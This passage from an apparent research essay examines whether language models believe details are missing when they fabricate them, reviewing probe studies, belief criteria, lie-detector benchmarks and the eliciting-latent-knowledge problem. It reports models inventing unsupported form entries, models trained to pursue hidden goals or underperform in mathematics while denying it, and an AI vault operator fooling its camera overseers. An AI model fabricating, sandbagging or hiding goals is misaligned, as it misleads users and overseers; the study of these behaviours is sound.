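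For missing details, the main problem is how the researchers measured credence. The question about the product had no "not specified" option, so a model that had registered the gap still had to divide its probability between "yes" and "no". A credence of 0.5 could mean that it had registered the gap or that it was confused. The researchers also took the measure from the model's output in reply to another question, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that such probabilities may not capture all of its uncertainty. A more direct test would run a probe for the unanswerable signal before and after RLHF. If the probe still detected unspecified features while the model claimed them four times as often, that would be good evidence that the model registers gaps and ignores them.

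### The same facts in a different format

Two studies from 2026 gave models the same information but varied the request. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) showed 13 models social media posts with counts of likes and replies, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of any reply. The models had to describe people's reactions in one of three formats. The first was ordinary prose, and the second was a machine-readable form in which any field could be left empty or marked "insufficient evidence". The third was a form with required fields, including a sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative reaction.

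The table shows how often the models described a reaction they had no access to.

| Model | Prose | Form with a way out | Required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine small open models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 fabricated an answer in 1 of 40 prose responses and in all 40 forms with required fields. The post was the same in both cases, so the model can't have known less when it filled in the forms. The middle column is the closest match to the expense form, which permits a blank. In that condition, GPT-5.5 always used the option not to answer and Opus usually did, while Sonnet and the open models mostly ignored it.

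The three Claude models handled required fields differently. Haiku refused all 40 times and explained in prose why it couldn't fill in the form honestly, although it had fabricated in more than half of its prose answers. Opus refused in 39 of 53 trials. Sonnet filled in the form. Usman concludes that resistance to this pressure comes from training and not from a model's size, which is plausible, but three models whose training is not public are too little evidence to establish it. Refusing also has a drawback, since software that expects a completed form will treat a paragraph of explanation as an error.

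In a second test, the models received 20 customer-support tickets about phone calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 again fabricated in 0% of prose answers and 100% of required forms. On the forms, it chose a sentiment such as "frustrated" all 20 times, but in the field for a customer quotation, which accepted any text, it always wrote that no quote was available. The Claude models didn't fabricate in any format, including Sonnet, which had described imaginary crowds 90% of the time. When the tickets came with transcripts, all four commercial models filled in every field correctly.

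Usman counts every specific answer as a fabrication, which is too strict for some fields. Thousands of likes are weak evidence that people approve of a post, and a high-priority ticket from someone who has already called three times probably comes from a frustrated customer. These answers resemble the "EUR" entry on the expense form, where the detail is missing but the guess is reasonable. An invented list of themes from unseen replies has no comparable evidence to support it.

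In a last experiment, software prevented five of the open models from breaking the form's format, though every field still allowed "insufficient evidence" or an empty answer. In 40 trials each, the models never used this option for sentiment, themes or the representative reaction, but two of them used it a total of 12 times for the level of controversy. Usman interprets this as the models declining to use the option where it would mean giving up an answer. That interpretation infers a motive from 12 cases, and controversy may instead have been harder to guess from a count of likes.

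### One added sentence

The other study is a small pilot. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) gave two models three-part questions and reference material that often covered only some of the parts. For example, a student asks whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English score it requires and whether a 70% average is enough, and the material covers only the first two. When the prompt simply supplied the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts. When Mohammadi added an instruction to answer only from the material and to say so where it didn't cover part of the question, the rate fell to zero. For Llama 3.1 8B it fell from 90% to 6%, but that model also began to withhold answers to 7% of the parts that the material did cover.

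The result held up when a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, judged the same replies. It put Haiku's rates at 85% without the instruction and 2% with it. Sonnet also found more of a subtler error that the instruction had not removed. It judged that Haiku's answer went beyond the material in 17% of the covered parts. In a typical case, the material said that most programmes require a score of 6.5, and Haiku said that the required score is 6.5. The study has only 30 cases, and one person wrote them all.

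Mohammadi counted any claim that the material didn't support, even a true one, so Haiku's 71% doesn't show that the model was making things up. The questions were about topics such as British visas and tuition fees, which a model learns about in training. Without the instruction, Haiku may reasonably have taken the material as a starting point and answered the rest from its own knowledge. The study does show that Haiku could recognise where the material ended and usually answered anyway until told not to.

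### Ignoring the truth or ranking it second

These results are hard to explain as ordinary lying. A liar wants someone to believe a particular falsehood, and it would be odd for a model to want that when a form requires an answer but not when the same form allows a blank. Honest error also explains GPT-5.5's behaviour poorly. The model reported the customer's mood as "frustrated" in one field and wrote "no quote available" in another field of the same form, so it probably hadn't just overlooked the missing transcript.

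GPT-5.5 also doesn't closely fit Frankfurt's description of a bullshitter, someone indifferent to the truth. Frankfurt says that most people treat the fact that a statement is false as a reason not to make it, though other reasons may easily outweigh it, while a bullshitter doesn't treat it as a reason at all. GPT-5.5 was honest when it answered in prose, and when it filled in a form, it used any option that let it avoid inventing an answer and wrote a disclaimer where a field had room for one. It invented answers only where an honest one would have broken the format. It seems to put following the format above telling the truth, which is also how OpenAI explained GPT-5.2's answers to questions about missing images.

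If a model ranks truth second, removing whatever ranks first should produce an honest answer, and for GPT-5.5, adding one option to each field was enough. The extra option should make little difference to a model that gives truth no weight. The open models come closer to that pattern, since most of them fabricated in nearly every answer, whatever the format. But they range from under one billion to 26 billion parameters, so they may have failed to detect that anything was missing. Indifference and failure to detect the gap would produce much the same answers, and Usman did not examine the models' hidden states, which could help distinguish the two.

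A model also doesn't seem to have a single attitude to the truth. Sonnet described the mood of a crowd it knew nothing about but refused to speak for a customer. Haiku was more honest in a rigid form than in prose. A person who behaved this way would seem to have different habits for different situations. It may be more accurate to call a particular answer indifferent to the truth than to call the model a bullshitter.

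### Whether a forced entry asserts anything

One could object that when GPT-5.5 picks "frustrated" from a fixed list, it isn't asserting anything, and so can neither lie nor bullshit. According to Kotzee, the most basic accounts of assertion explain it by its social function, which is to pass on the truth so that people can share useful information. An entry in a required field serves this function badly. The field will be filled in whether or not anyone knows the answer, so, as the form's designer should know, the presence of an entry doesn't show whether there was any evidence.

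The person who reads the result often isn't the designer, though. A manager may read on a chart that 60% of callers were frustrated without knowing that the software required an answer for every call. That manager will take the entries as reports of how callers felt. Frankfurt held that people inevitably produce bullshit when they have to talk about things they don't know, and a required field puts the model in that position thousands of times a day. Much of the responsibility then lies with the designer, who asked for answers that nobody could give and passed them on as data.

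The charge of indifference still partly applies to GPT-5.5, since Haiku and Opus showed that refusing was possible. Opus sometimes returned a short machine-readable message with the status "insufficient data" and a reason, which software could at least process. GPT-5.5 could also have used the free-text field, where it had already written that it had no quote, to warn about the sentiment.

### Deception without intent

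If the model's intentions are so hard to establish, one option is to define deception without them. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) borrow such a definition from research on animals. Deception occurs when a receiver responds to a signal according to its usual meaning, that meaning is untrue, and the sender benefits. A harmless hoverfly with a wasp's stripes deceives birds in this sense, regardless of what it intends. For a language model, Taylor and Bergen count as a benefit anything that helps it carry out its instructions.

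One study tested 18 models in simple games where each player chooses between two options and the model can send the other player a message. In some games, misleading the other player could win points. In others it was useless, because the payoffs were all zero or the other player had already moved. Every model misrepresented its choice in at least some conditions, and the models generally did so more often when it could win them points. One would look for this sensitivity to benefit in a deceiver, but an indifferent speaker need not show it. In a similar test with the expense form, the assistant could be told that the accountant has already approved the claim and that nobody will read the entry. If it invented dates just as often, it was probably not inventing them for their effect on the reader.

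Functional definitions apply less clearly to an invented date than to a false message in a game. Taylor and Bergen require the output to communicate the opposite of a truth available to the model, and the true date was not available. The invented date meets their definition only if it also communicates that the receipt showed a date, which the model could see was false.

The survey *AI Deception* treats a false output as more than a mistake if it affects the listener, becomes more likely as its benefit to the model increases, and recurs reliably in similar situations. The survey also uses benefit to the model to separate deception from bullshit, where any benefit is a coincidence. By this standard, the shop assistant trained by Liang and colleagues looks like a deceiver. Training rewarded it for pleasing shoppers, which made the assurances much more common, and shoppers who received unverified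 claims tended to make worse choices. Liang and colleagues call the same behaviour bullshit because the model's claims no longer tracked its credences. Both descriptions can be correct, since calling it deception concerns why the behaviour spread, while calling it bullshit concerns how each answer relates to what the model believes.

Intent-based definitions would require more from the shop assistant, such as written reasoning in which it planned to mislead the shopper. The survey's functional definition doesn't require this, but it still depends on what the signaller believes, because one of its conditions is that the listener ends up with a different belief. To apply it to the assistant that wrote "14 March", we would have to know whether the assistant believed anything about the date.

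## Whether the internal signal is a belief

The three views of the invented date differ mainly on what the unanswerable signal is. If the signal amounts to a belief that the receipt has no date, writing "14 March" contradicts that belief and could be a lie. If it is only information that researchers can read off the hidden states, the entry contradicts nothing the assistant believes and looks more like an error. On the indifference view, the assistant may well believe that the date is missing, but the belief has too little influence on what it writes.

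### Tracks in the snow

A successful probe shows that an observer can extract information from a model, but this doesn't establish that the model believes it. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with tracks in the snow: a person can learn about the local wildlife from them, but the snow doesn't know which animals passed. Liu and colleagues used a probe to monitor a reasoning model. When the probe estimated that a problem was probably unanswerable, their software added a written prompt that encouraged the model to abstain. Because the software acted on the probe's reading, this tells us little about whether the model could have acted on the same information by itself.

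Even a state that represents the world need not be a belief. Hofweber and colleagues point out that you can imagine being the head chef of a French restaurant when you aren't, but believing it would be a mistake, because beliefs are supposed to be true. They argue that a model trained only to predict text has no states that must meet this standard. Its states serve their function if they help predict the next word, and a false but simpler picture of the world might do that better. Further training that rewards truthful answers can give the states a new function.

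On this account, it matters how developers trained the model. OpenAI rewarded GPT-5 for admitting that an image was missing, so a state in GPT-5 that tracks missing material could plausibly have the function of tracking it accurately. Liang and colleagues gave their shop assistant extra training that rewarded it for pleasing shoppers, which is a different function. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human raters reward what they believe to be true and are sometimes wrong.

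Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that the aim of a model's training doesn't settle whether it has beliefs. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet people track the truth about many things because doing so is useful. A model could likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text. They would call a state belief-like if it functions as a belief, and they propose four requirements for this, each a matter of degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

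### Accuracy

To count as beliefs, the signals researchers decode from a model's internal state should mostly be accurate on matters where the model ought to have true beliefs. We attribute beliefs to a system partly to explain its success, and false beliefs would rarely explain it. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting a stranger's language, where we start by assuming the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. Whether a short receipt shows a date is about as obvious as anything in a prompt can be.

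Probes for the unanswerable signal are usually right, at least on questions about a passage, and some of their apparent errors are mistakes in the datasets' labels. Lavi and colleagues examined 100 questions that their method appeared to misclassify, and attributed 26 to the labels and 53 to the method. The rest were mostly unclear questions or passages.

A probe's accuracy alone is weak evidence of what it detects, because the property researchers are looking for can coincide with others. Herrmann and Levinstein earlier retested some probes that appeared to detect whether a model took a statement to be true. The probes were more than 80% accurate on common facts, but only 40% to 60% accurate when the test included negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". They had therefore learned something other than truth. A probe for unanswerable questions might similarly detect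 that a passage is only loosely related to the question. Kamiński and colleagues' word-frequency and shuffled-label controls rule out some explanations of this kind, but not all.

### Coherence

Beliefs should be coherent. A model that believes the receipt has no date should reject the statement that it has one, and rewording the question should make no difference. Herrmann and Levinstein also want the internal state to cover combinations of statements, such as "the receipt has no date and the amount is 42.50". Without some coherence, they argue, there would be no answer to what the model really believes.

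For the undated receipt, coherence makes numerical demands. Let m be the assistant's credence that the receipt shows no purchase date, and let c(d) be its credence that the receipt shows the date d. The receipt shows one date or none, so the credences for all the possible dates must satisfy

Σ c(d) = 1 − m

If m is 0.97, the assistant's credences in all the possible dates on the receipt should add up to 0.03, so it can't coherently give 0.5 to "the receipt is dated 14 March". Its credences about when the purchase took place should add up to 1, because the purchase happened on some day. None of the probe experiments described so far checked these totals, and the probes couldn't have done so in their current form because they score whole questions rather than statements about particular dates.

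Researchers could get the numbers from the model's replies instead. Hofweber and colleagues define a model's credence in a statement p by asking "Is it the case that p?" and comparing the probabilities of its possible replies:

credence in p = A / (A + D)

The model's credence in a claim is A/(A + D), where A is the total probability of replies that agree, such as "yes" or "indeed", and D is the total probability of replies that disagree. A model that agrees with probability 0.06 and disagrees with probability 0.54 has a credence of 0.1. The formula ignores all other replies, which is sensible when they are evasions, but when a detail is missing, one of them is the right answer. If a model gives 0.02 to "yes", 0.02 to "no" and 0.96 to "the receipt doesn't say", its credence in "the purchase was on 14 March" is 0.5, even though it has replied as well as it could. It would be better to ask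 whether the receipt shows a date, because that question has a definite answer.

Hofweber and colleagues' formula has a further problem as a way to catch lies. They note that it measures "revealed" belief and fails for a model that can lie, because such a model may answer the question falsely too.

Coherence also requires the model to give a matching answer when asked whether it was given the information. The six models that Treviño and colleagues tested mostly failed to do this, though newer and larger ones may do better. In *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026), telling a smaller model a rate changed the estimate it reported but not its later behaviour, while showing it a record changed its behaviour but not the estimate. Reports and behaviour agreed more closely in larger models, such as Qwen3.8-27B. This suggests that a state could be incoherent in a small model and fairly coherent in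 a large one, although the experiment didn't test missing details.

Asking the assistant for the date many times would be a rougher check. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, had models answer the same trivia questions 30 times each. A model gave more than ten different answers to some questions, and gave the same wrong answer at least half the time to others. Probes on the hidden states identified the scattered answers well, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90, but the persistent errors poorly, at 0.59 to 0.67. If the assistant wrote a different date each time, it would be hard to argue that it believed any of them, but if it kept writing "14 March", the cause could be a belief or a habit.

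### Uniformity

Researchers should be able to decode the state the same way for every subject. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a practical requirement, since it would let researchers read a model's beliefs on questions where they don't already know them. They would not count a direction as a single code if it means "true" for cities and "false" for numbers.

The signal transfers fairly well from one set of passages to another. On new datasets, the share of unanswerable questions that Lavi and colleagues' method caught fell by only 7.4% on average, compared with 30.2% for a trained classifier. But the threshold separating answerable from unanswerable questions had to change for the SelfAware questions, which have no passage. Their directions achieved F1 scores of 46 to 57 on these questions with the original threshold and 71 to 79 with a new one. The same reading could therefore mean that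 the answer is missing in one setting and present in another.

Different reasons for abstaining also have mostly separate directions. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) used pairs of questions that shared a template to compare the directions for ambiguous questions, questions about invented people and works, and harmful requests in a small model, Qwen3-4B. Where the directions worked best, the angles between them were 79 to 85 degrees, and 90 would mean no overlap. *Dr. No* (2026) similarly found that, in models that answer questions about images, features linked to abstaining transferred unevenly from one source of unanswerability to another.

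Probes for correctness also transfer poorly between tasks. Orgad and colleagues trained them on ten datasets, including trivia, mathematics and film reviews, and tested each on the other nine. The probes carried over mainly between tasks that needed similar skills, such as recalling facts. On other tasks, they rarely beat a simple score based on the probabilities of the answer's words, even though the researchers also counted a probe as successful if its predictions were consistently the reverse of the truth. They concluded that models have several "skill-specific" ways of encoding truth. They ran the probes on answers the model had already written, so the result applies to missing details only by analogy.

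The assistant could still have a belief about this receipt without uniformity, since Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model could track the truth piecemeal. But a lack of uniformity does make it risky to use a probe trained on encyclopedia passages to accuse a model of lying on an expense form.

### Use

The model must also use the state as one uses a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate this with a model asked whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple into the rain. Researchers find the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" and push it towards "false". If the model now recommends the newspaper because it offers at least some protection, it was apparently using the state as a belief. It has given the advice that would make sense if umbrellas didn't work, rather than just refusing to answer or breaking down.

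Experiments on the unanswerable signal have not reached this standard. Erasing it made one model fabricate more, so it has some influence. Lavi and colleagues showed a much stronger effect by pushing hidden states along a direction they had identified. At full strength, the models abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones. Pushing the opposite way cut these rates to 19.4% and 2.0%. But they measured only whether the models abstained, and the results would look the same whether the direction represented "the passage lacks the answer" or simply made the model decline.

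Itai and colleagues came a little closer to showing a change of belief. They asked Qwen3-4B when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance, without specifying which bill. Normally the model gave a confident wrong answer. When they added the direction for ambiguous questions, it wrote in its reasoning that there were several pieces of legislation and asked which one the user meant. A change of belief should have this effect, though this is a single example. In another example, they asked who played a nonexistent character in a film. The model at first wrote that it didn't recall the character, but when they subtracted the direction for refusing harmful requests, it invented an actress. A belief about what is harmful should not affect an answer about a film's cast, so that direction seems partly to suppress answers in general. Itai and colleagues leave open what the directions represent.

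The results of Orgad and colleagues also count against the idea that the model uses the signal. They had a probe choose among a model's 30 answers to each question. For some kinds of error, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points, which suggests that the model had made little use of the information available to the probe when it chose its own answer.

Testing for use is difficult because a believer's actions also depend on its aims. Herrmann and Levinstein note that true beliefs help both honest and deceptive speakers, but that the two behave differently. A liar who knows that the receipt has no date still writes one. She might use her knowledge to pick a date that nobody can check, or to avoid a Sunday when the shop was closed. So the signal's failure to stop the assistant from inventing dates doesn't show that the assistant lacks the belief.

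### Information cut off from reasoning and report

Some mental states influence behaviour without being beliefs. In 1978 the philosopher Stephen Stich called such states subdoxastic, meaning "below belief". The mental rules of grammar are a standard example. English speakers hear at once that "the furniture are old" is wrong, but many can't state the rule they rely on.

Stich thought these states differ from beliefs in two ways. People ordinarily can't become aware of them and report them, and the states are largely cut off from general reasoning. He imagined someone who has a rule of grammar stored in this way and also believes that, if the rule holds, the linguist Noam Chomsky is badly mistaken. If this person believed the rule, they could conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. They don't draw this conclusion, because the stored rule plays no part in that sort of reasoning.

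The signal that a question is unanswerable could be subdoxastic in this sense. It might affect how likely the assistant is to abstain without being available for anything else. If so, it would be wrong to call the assistant a liar. Similarly, a native speaker asked for a rule of grammar may misstate it while following it in the same sentence, and we wouldn't say she had lied.

Many models can say that a detail is missing when asked, but the question gives them a new chance to work this out, so the reply may not reflect what they believed when they first answered. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tested agents that move through a simple grid. In some cases a model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and still chose to move that way. The researchers warn that asking may bring out information that played no part in the original decision, so they analysed the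 reports separately. Similarly, an assistant that writes "14 March" and, when asked a minute later, replies "there is no date on the receipt" could have worked this out only after the question.

The model that invented a phone number had first concluded in writing that it should ask for one. That conclusion is a better candidate for a belief, because it was available to every later step, whether the model was reasoning, replying or acting. It was at least not cut off in the way Stich described.

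### Beliefs as inner states and beliefs as patterns of behaviour

The four requirements assume that a belief is something inside the model. Many philosophers agree that beliefs are inner representations, which a mind stores, takes to be true and uses in reasoning. Others hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act, speak and react as if it were true, whatever is happening inside. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) repeats an argument of this second kind, that even if we call an animal's state a "data-structure", we will still predict the animal's behaviour by reasoning about what it believes.

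Herrmann and Levinstein accept that, on many accounts, beliefs don't need inner representations. They look inside language models for practical reasons. An economist can find out which of two events a person thinks more likely by offering a dollar if one of them happens and letting the person choose which event. A model can't collect the dollar and may not want it, but researchers can read and alter every number in its hidden states. In 2024 they could also argue that models produced little behaviour besides text. That reason is weaker now that agents fill in forms, send messages and carry out long tasks.

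In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) test for belief using only a model's behaviour. They infer a single number from the model's outputs, interpret it as a degree of belief, and test whether it predicts how the model will respond to new prompts. They conclude that it is useful to describe highly capable models as having beliefs, and that the predictions generally improve as models become more capable.

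For some models, the answer depends on which theory of belief is used. In Usman's test with untranscribed phone calls, GPT-5.5 invented a customer's mood only where the form required one. It behaved as if it believed it had no transcript but put the format first, and on a behavioural theory that is enough for belief, without evidence from a probe. The small open models in the same study fabricated in almost every format, so on a behavioural theory they would not believe that anything was missing, even if a probe could detect the gap every time. Someone who takes beliefs to be inner representations could disagree about both GPT-5.5 and the small models.

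Claude Sonnet 4.6 is harder to classify, since it described the reactions of a crowd it hadn't seen but wouldn't speak for a customer it hadn't heard. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that when people's behaviour only partly fits a belief, there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether they hold it. If the same is true of models, some invented answers will be neither clearly lies nor clearly errors, however much researchers learn about the hidden states.

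### Three working tests

Researchers who measure lying can't wait for philosophers to agree, so they adopt working definitions of belief.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when it is under no pressure to lie. They ask about a fact three times in neutral terms and, for yes-or-no facts, add two indirect questions. Then they put the model in a situation that rewards a false statement, such as writing publicity for a company, and count a statement that contradicts the belief as a lie. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, they treat the model as having no belief on the matter, so it can't have lied. Among the models they tested, the rate of lying ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. When they removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier answer had been true, its reply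 agreed with their verdict 83.6% of the time.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, use a similar definition, except that the belief belongs to the model's default assistant. They ask the ordinary "helpful assistant" each question five times and take its consistent answer as the default belief. Anything that contradicts this counts as a lie, even if the model is playing a flat-earther at the time. They chose this definition for reasons of safety, since users see the same falsehood either way.

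*Telling FIBS* treats a model as believing a statement if the context contains clear evidence for it, if the model asserts it once researchers remove a source of pressure, or if training required the model to learn it.

These definitions work best when there is a fact for the model to state. If the assistant gives a different date each time it is asked neutrally for the purchase date, it has no belief under the MASK definition, so its entry can't be a lie. If it says "14 March" every time, that is its belief and the entry is honest. If it always replies that the receipt doesn't show one, it also has no belief about the date. None of these results captures what makes the entry suspicious, so the researchers would have to ask instead whether the receipt shows a date. The table gives the belief that each definition would then assign.

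| When asked whether the receipt shows a date, the assistant | MASK | Default assistant | *Telling FIBS*, evidence in the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| always says no | No date | No date | No date |
| always says yes | A date | A date | No date |
| gives varying answers | No belief | No belief | No date |

If belief is judged by the evidence in the context, the assistant believes the date is missing in every row, because the receipt plainly has no date. This is a convenient way to label training data for competent models, but it can't show whether the assistant made an honest error, because an assistant that overlooked the missing date would still count as believing it was missing. In the first row, "14 March" is a lie only if the entry also conveys that the date came from the receipt.

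von Klinski and colleagues also found a weakness in lie detectors that matters for forms. In one of their tests, the model had to give the answer to a sum in square brackets. The right answer appeared in round brackets, which broke the instruction, and a wrong one appeared in square brackets. With Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes ranked the wrong answers as more truthful, with AUROCs of 0.03 to 0.39, and the exception failed completely on another test. These probes had partly learned to detect obedience. Such a probe might well pass an invented date in a required field and object to an honest blank. A new probe, whose training included true answers that broke the instructions, made no errors on this test.

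### The network or the assistant

It is also unclear whose belief the signal would be. The network is the trained program, which can write in the voice of a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a helpful assistant, and the assistant is one of the characters it produces. An author knows that a letter in her novel is a forgery, but her hero thinks it is genuine. When the hero vouches for the letter, neither of them is lying. If the signal that a question is unanswerable belongs to the network the way knowledge of the forgery belongs to the author, the assistant might be as sincere as the hero when it invents an answer.

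An experiment in *Telling FIBS* shows how far a character's apparent beliefs can depart from the network's training. The researchers trained a model to steer customers towards a fictional cloud company only when its instructions marked them as enterprise clients, and to deny having this goal. Their probe flagged 94% of its denials to enterprise customers as false, but only 2% of its denials to free-tier customers, even though the network was the same. The researchers suggest that the character who serves free customers "believes" it has no hidden goal.

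Another of their models was trained to underperform in mathematics and to deny doing so. The probe did little better than chance on these denials, with an AUROC of 0.63, and the researchers concluded that the model may not have believed it had the goal in that context. But by their own third ground for belief, the model should count as believing it because of its training. They gave the probe more weight than the training, which is reasonable but makes the probe part of the definition of the belief it is supposed to detect.

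The distinction between network and character matters less for the expense form. Nobody has asked the assistant to play a part, and whichever of them holds the belief has the receipt in front of it. The novelist's excuse also depends on readers knowing that they are reading a novel, and an accountant reading the form isn't told that any of it is invented.

### An experiment that would decide most

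The missing test is a fuller version of the umbrella example. Researchers would give an assistant receipts with and without dates, find the direction in its hidden states that separates them, and then raise or lower the signal while it reads a new receipt. They should not choose the direction for its power to make the model abstain, as Lavi and colleagues did, because that would build in part of the result. They would then look at four things:

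- **The entry:** whether the assistant writes a date or leaves the field blank.
- **Hedges:** whether it marks the date as assumed, or mentions a gap in its covering note.
- **Follow-up replies:** what it says when someone asks whether the receipt shows a date.
- **Later actions:** whether it does what its instructions require for undated receipts.

The last item can borrow from Stich's example. Suppose the instructions say to file claims with undated receipts under code B and all others under code A. Writing "B" is neither a refusal nor a hedge, so a switch that only made the model decline to answer wouldn't produce it. The assistant would have to combine the information that the date is missing with a rule it has just read. The amount should stay correct throughout. Pushing the hidden states equally far in a random direction, or in the direction for refusing harmful requests, should not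 have the same effects.

| What changes when researchers raise the signal | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The entry, hedges, replies and filing code | The signal works as a belief |
| Only the entry, which becomes a blank or a refusal | The signal is a switch for abstaining |
| The replies and filing code, but not the entry | The assistant believes the date is missing and writes one anyway |
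| Nothing | The model makes no use of the signal, or the researchers found the wrong direction |

The third result would leave a choice between lying and indifference, but it would make an honest error very unlikely.

Lowering the signal on undated receipts is the more important half of the experiment. Pushing the signal far enough towards "missing" might work like telling the assistant that the receipt has no date, which would show only that it can use such information when someone supplies it. If lowering the signal led the assistant to say that the receipt was dated and to file the claim under code A, it must have been relying on that signal before anyone interfered. If doing so changed nothing, the assistant either never relied on the signal or holds the same information somewhere else.

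## The problem of getting a model to report what it knows

The employee and the accountant can't inspect the assistant's hidden states. They can ask it a plain question, such as whether the receipt shows a purchase date, but its answer may be no more reliable than "14 March" was. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They wanted a way to train a model to report what it has worked out internally, even when nobody can check the report.

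### The guarded diamond

Christiano and colleagues imagine a vault that protects a diamond. It has a camera and too many anti-theft devices for its owner to operate, so an AI system operates them. The core of the system is a predictor that takes the camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through possible actions and carries out those whose predicted footage looks good to people.

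Some plans will look good on camera even though the diamond is gone. A plan might swap the diamond for a fake, or make the camera keep showing a diamond after a robber has taken the real one. To predict the tampered camera's footage correctly, the predictor must take into account that the camera no longer shows the room. In that sense it "knows" about the tampering, although the footage it predicts looks normal. Extra cameras would help only until the system found a plan that fooled them all.

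The proposed remedy is a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions in ordinary language. Before approving a plan, the owner would ask the reporter whether the diamond will still be on its pedestal, and reject the plan if the answer was no.

### Two reporters that training cannot tell apart

To train a reporter, people need questions whose answers they know. They can get these from simple situations, such as a vault run by a weak AI, where any tampering is obvious. They hope the reporter will still answer truthfully when a stronger system makes plans that nobody can follow.

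Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's conclusions into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator looks through the points until it finds the diamond. The human simulator ignores those conclusions. It works out what a person would believe after seeing the actions and the footage. In symbols:

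direct translator: answer = T(z)

human simulator: answer = H(a, v)

Here z is the predictor's internal state, a is the sequence of actions and v is the footage. In every training example the person's belief is correct, so T(z) equals H(a, v) and both reporters have the same training error. When a plan removes the diamond but fools the camera, the translator's answer is that the diamond is gone, and the simulator's is that it is safe.

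Nobody knows which of the two this training would produce. If people mislabel some examples, training favours the simulator, which reproduces their mistakes. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works in the worst case, so they rejected any method for which they could describe a plausible failure, however unlikely. Their example is therefore a reason not to rely on this training, not a prediction that real models will become human simulators.

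### A gap that researchers made themselves

Fabrication is an easy case of the problem when researchers remove the detail themselves, because they know where it is missing without asking any model. For example, they could collect 1,000 dated receipts and delete the purchase date from half of them, leaving the closing date of a special offer on all of them. They could then train a probe on the hidden state just before the date field and test it on receipts from other shops, including those for which the assistant then invents a date.

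A human simulator would do no harm here, because anyone who looks at a short receipt can correctly tell whether it has a purchase date. A person's conclusion could be wrong if the date might be somewhere in 3,000 emails that nobody had time to read.

The labels still describe the receipts, not what the assistant believed about them. "No date" is the right label for an undated receipt even if the assistant mistook the offer's closing date for the purchase date.

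### A gap that nobody can confirm

Suppose the form also has a field for the restaurant's tax number, which the receipt doesn't show. Such numbers are public, so the assistant may have learned some of them in training, but nobody has a list of which ones. It enters a number that the public register shows is wrong, but the register can't show whether the assistant never learned the right number or learned it and failed to use it. Gekhman and colleagues found that a model can contain an answer it never produces in 1,000 attempts, so testing the assistant repeatedly wouldn't settle this either.

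Researchers could try to train a reporter to answer the question "Does the model have this restaurant's phone number?" They would start with cases where they were sure of the answer. The answer is "yes" if the model reliably gives the right number, since phone numbers are too long to guess, and "no" if the researchers made up the restaurant. Most of the restaurants in the "yes" group would probably be large chains, so a reporter could do well in training by answering "yes" whenever a person would expect the model to have the number.

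| Restaurant | Used in training | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large chain, number learned and reliably given | Yes | Has it | Has it |
| Made up by the researchers | Yes | Doesn't have it | Doesn't have it |
| Small restaurant, number learned but never given | No | Has it | Doesn't have it |
| Large chain, number never learned | No | Doesn't have it | Has it |

In the last row, the human simulator would report an invented number as correct because the restaurant is famous. Claude 3.5 Haiku made much the same mistake when it recognised Andrej Karpathy's name and credited him with a paper he didn't write. More training examples would help only if they included restaurants like those in the last two rows, which nobody can label.

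### Finding truth from consistency alone

One response is to do without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, relied on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They wrote out each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the hidden state for each version. They subtracted the average "Yes" state from all the "Yes" states and did the same for "No", so that a probe couldn't simply detect which word had come last. Then they fitted a linear probe to make this quantity as small as possible:

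loss = [p₁ − (1 − p₂)]² + min(p₁, p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the probe gives to the "Yes" and "No" versions being true. The part in square brackets is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The other part penalises a probe that stays consistent by giving everything 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, two probabilities of 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, and a contradictory 0.9 and 0.8 give a loss of 1.13.

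Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probe was right 71.2% of the time and the models' own answers 67.2%. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models, which weakens this result as evidence of hidden knowledge. The extra text may have confused UnifiedQA without leading it to imitate wrong answers.

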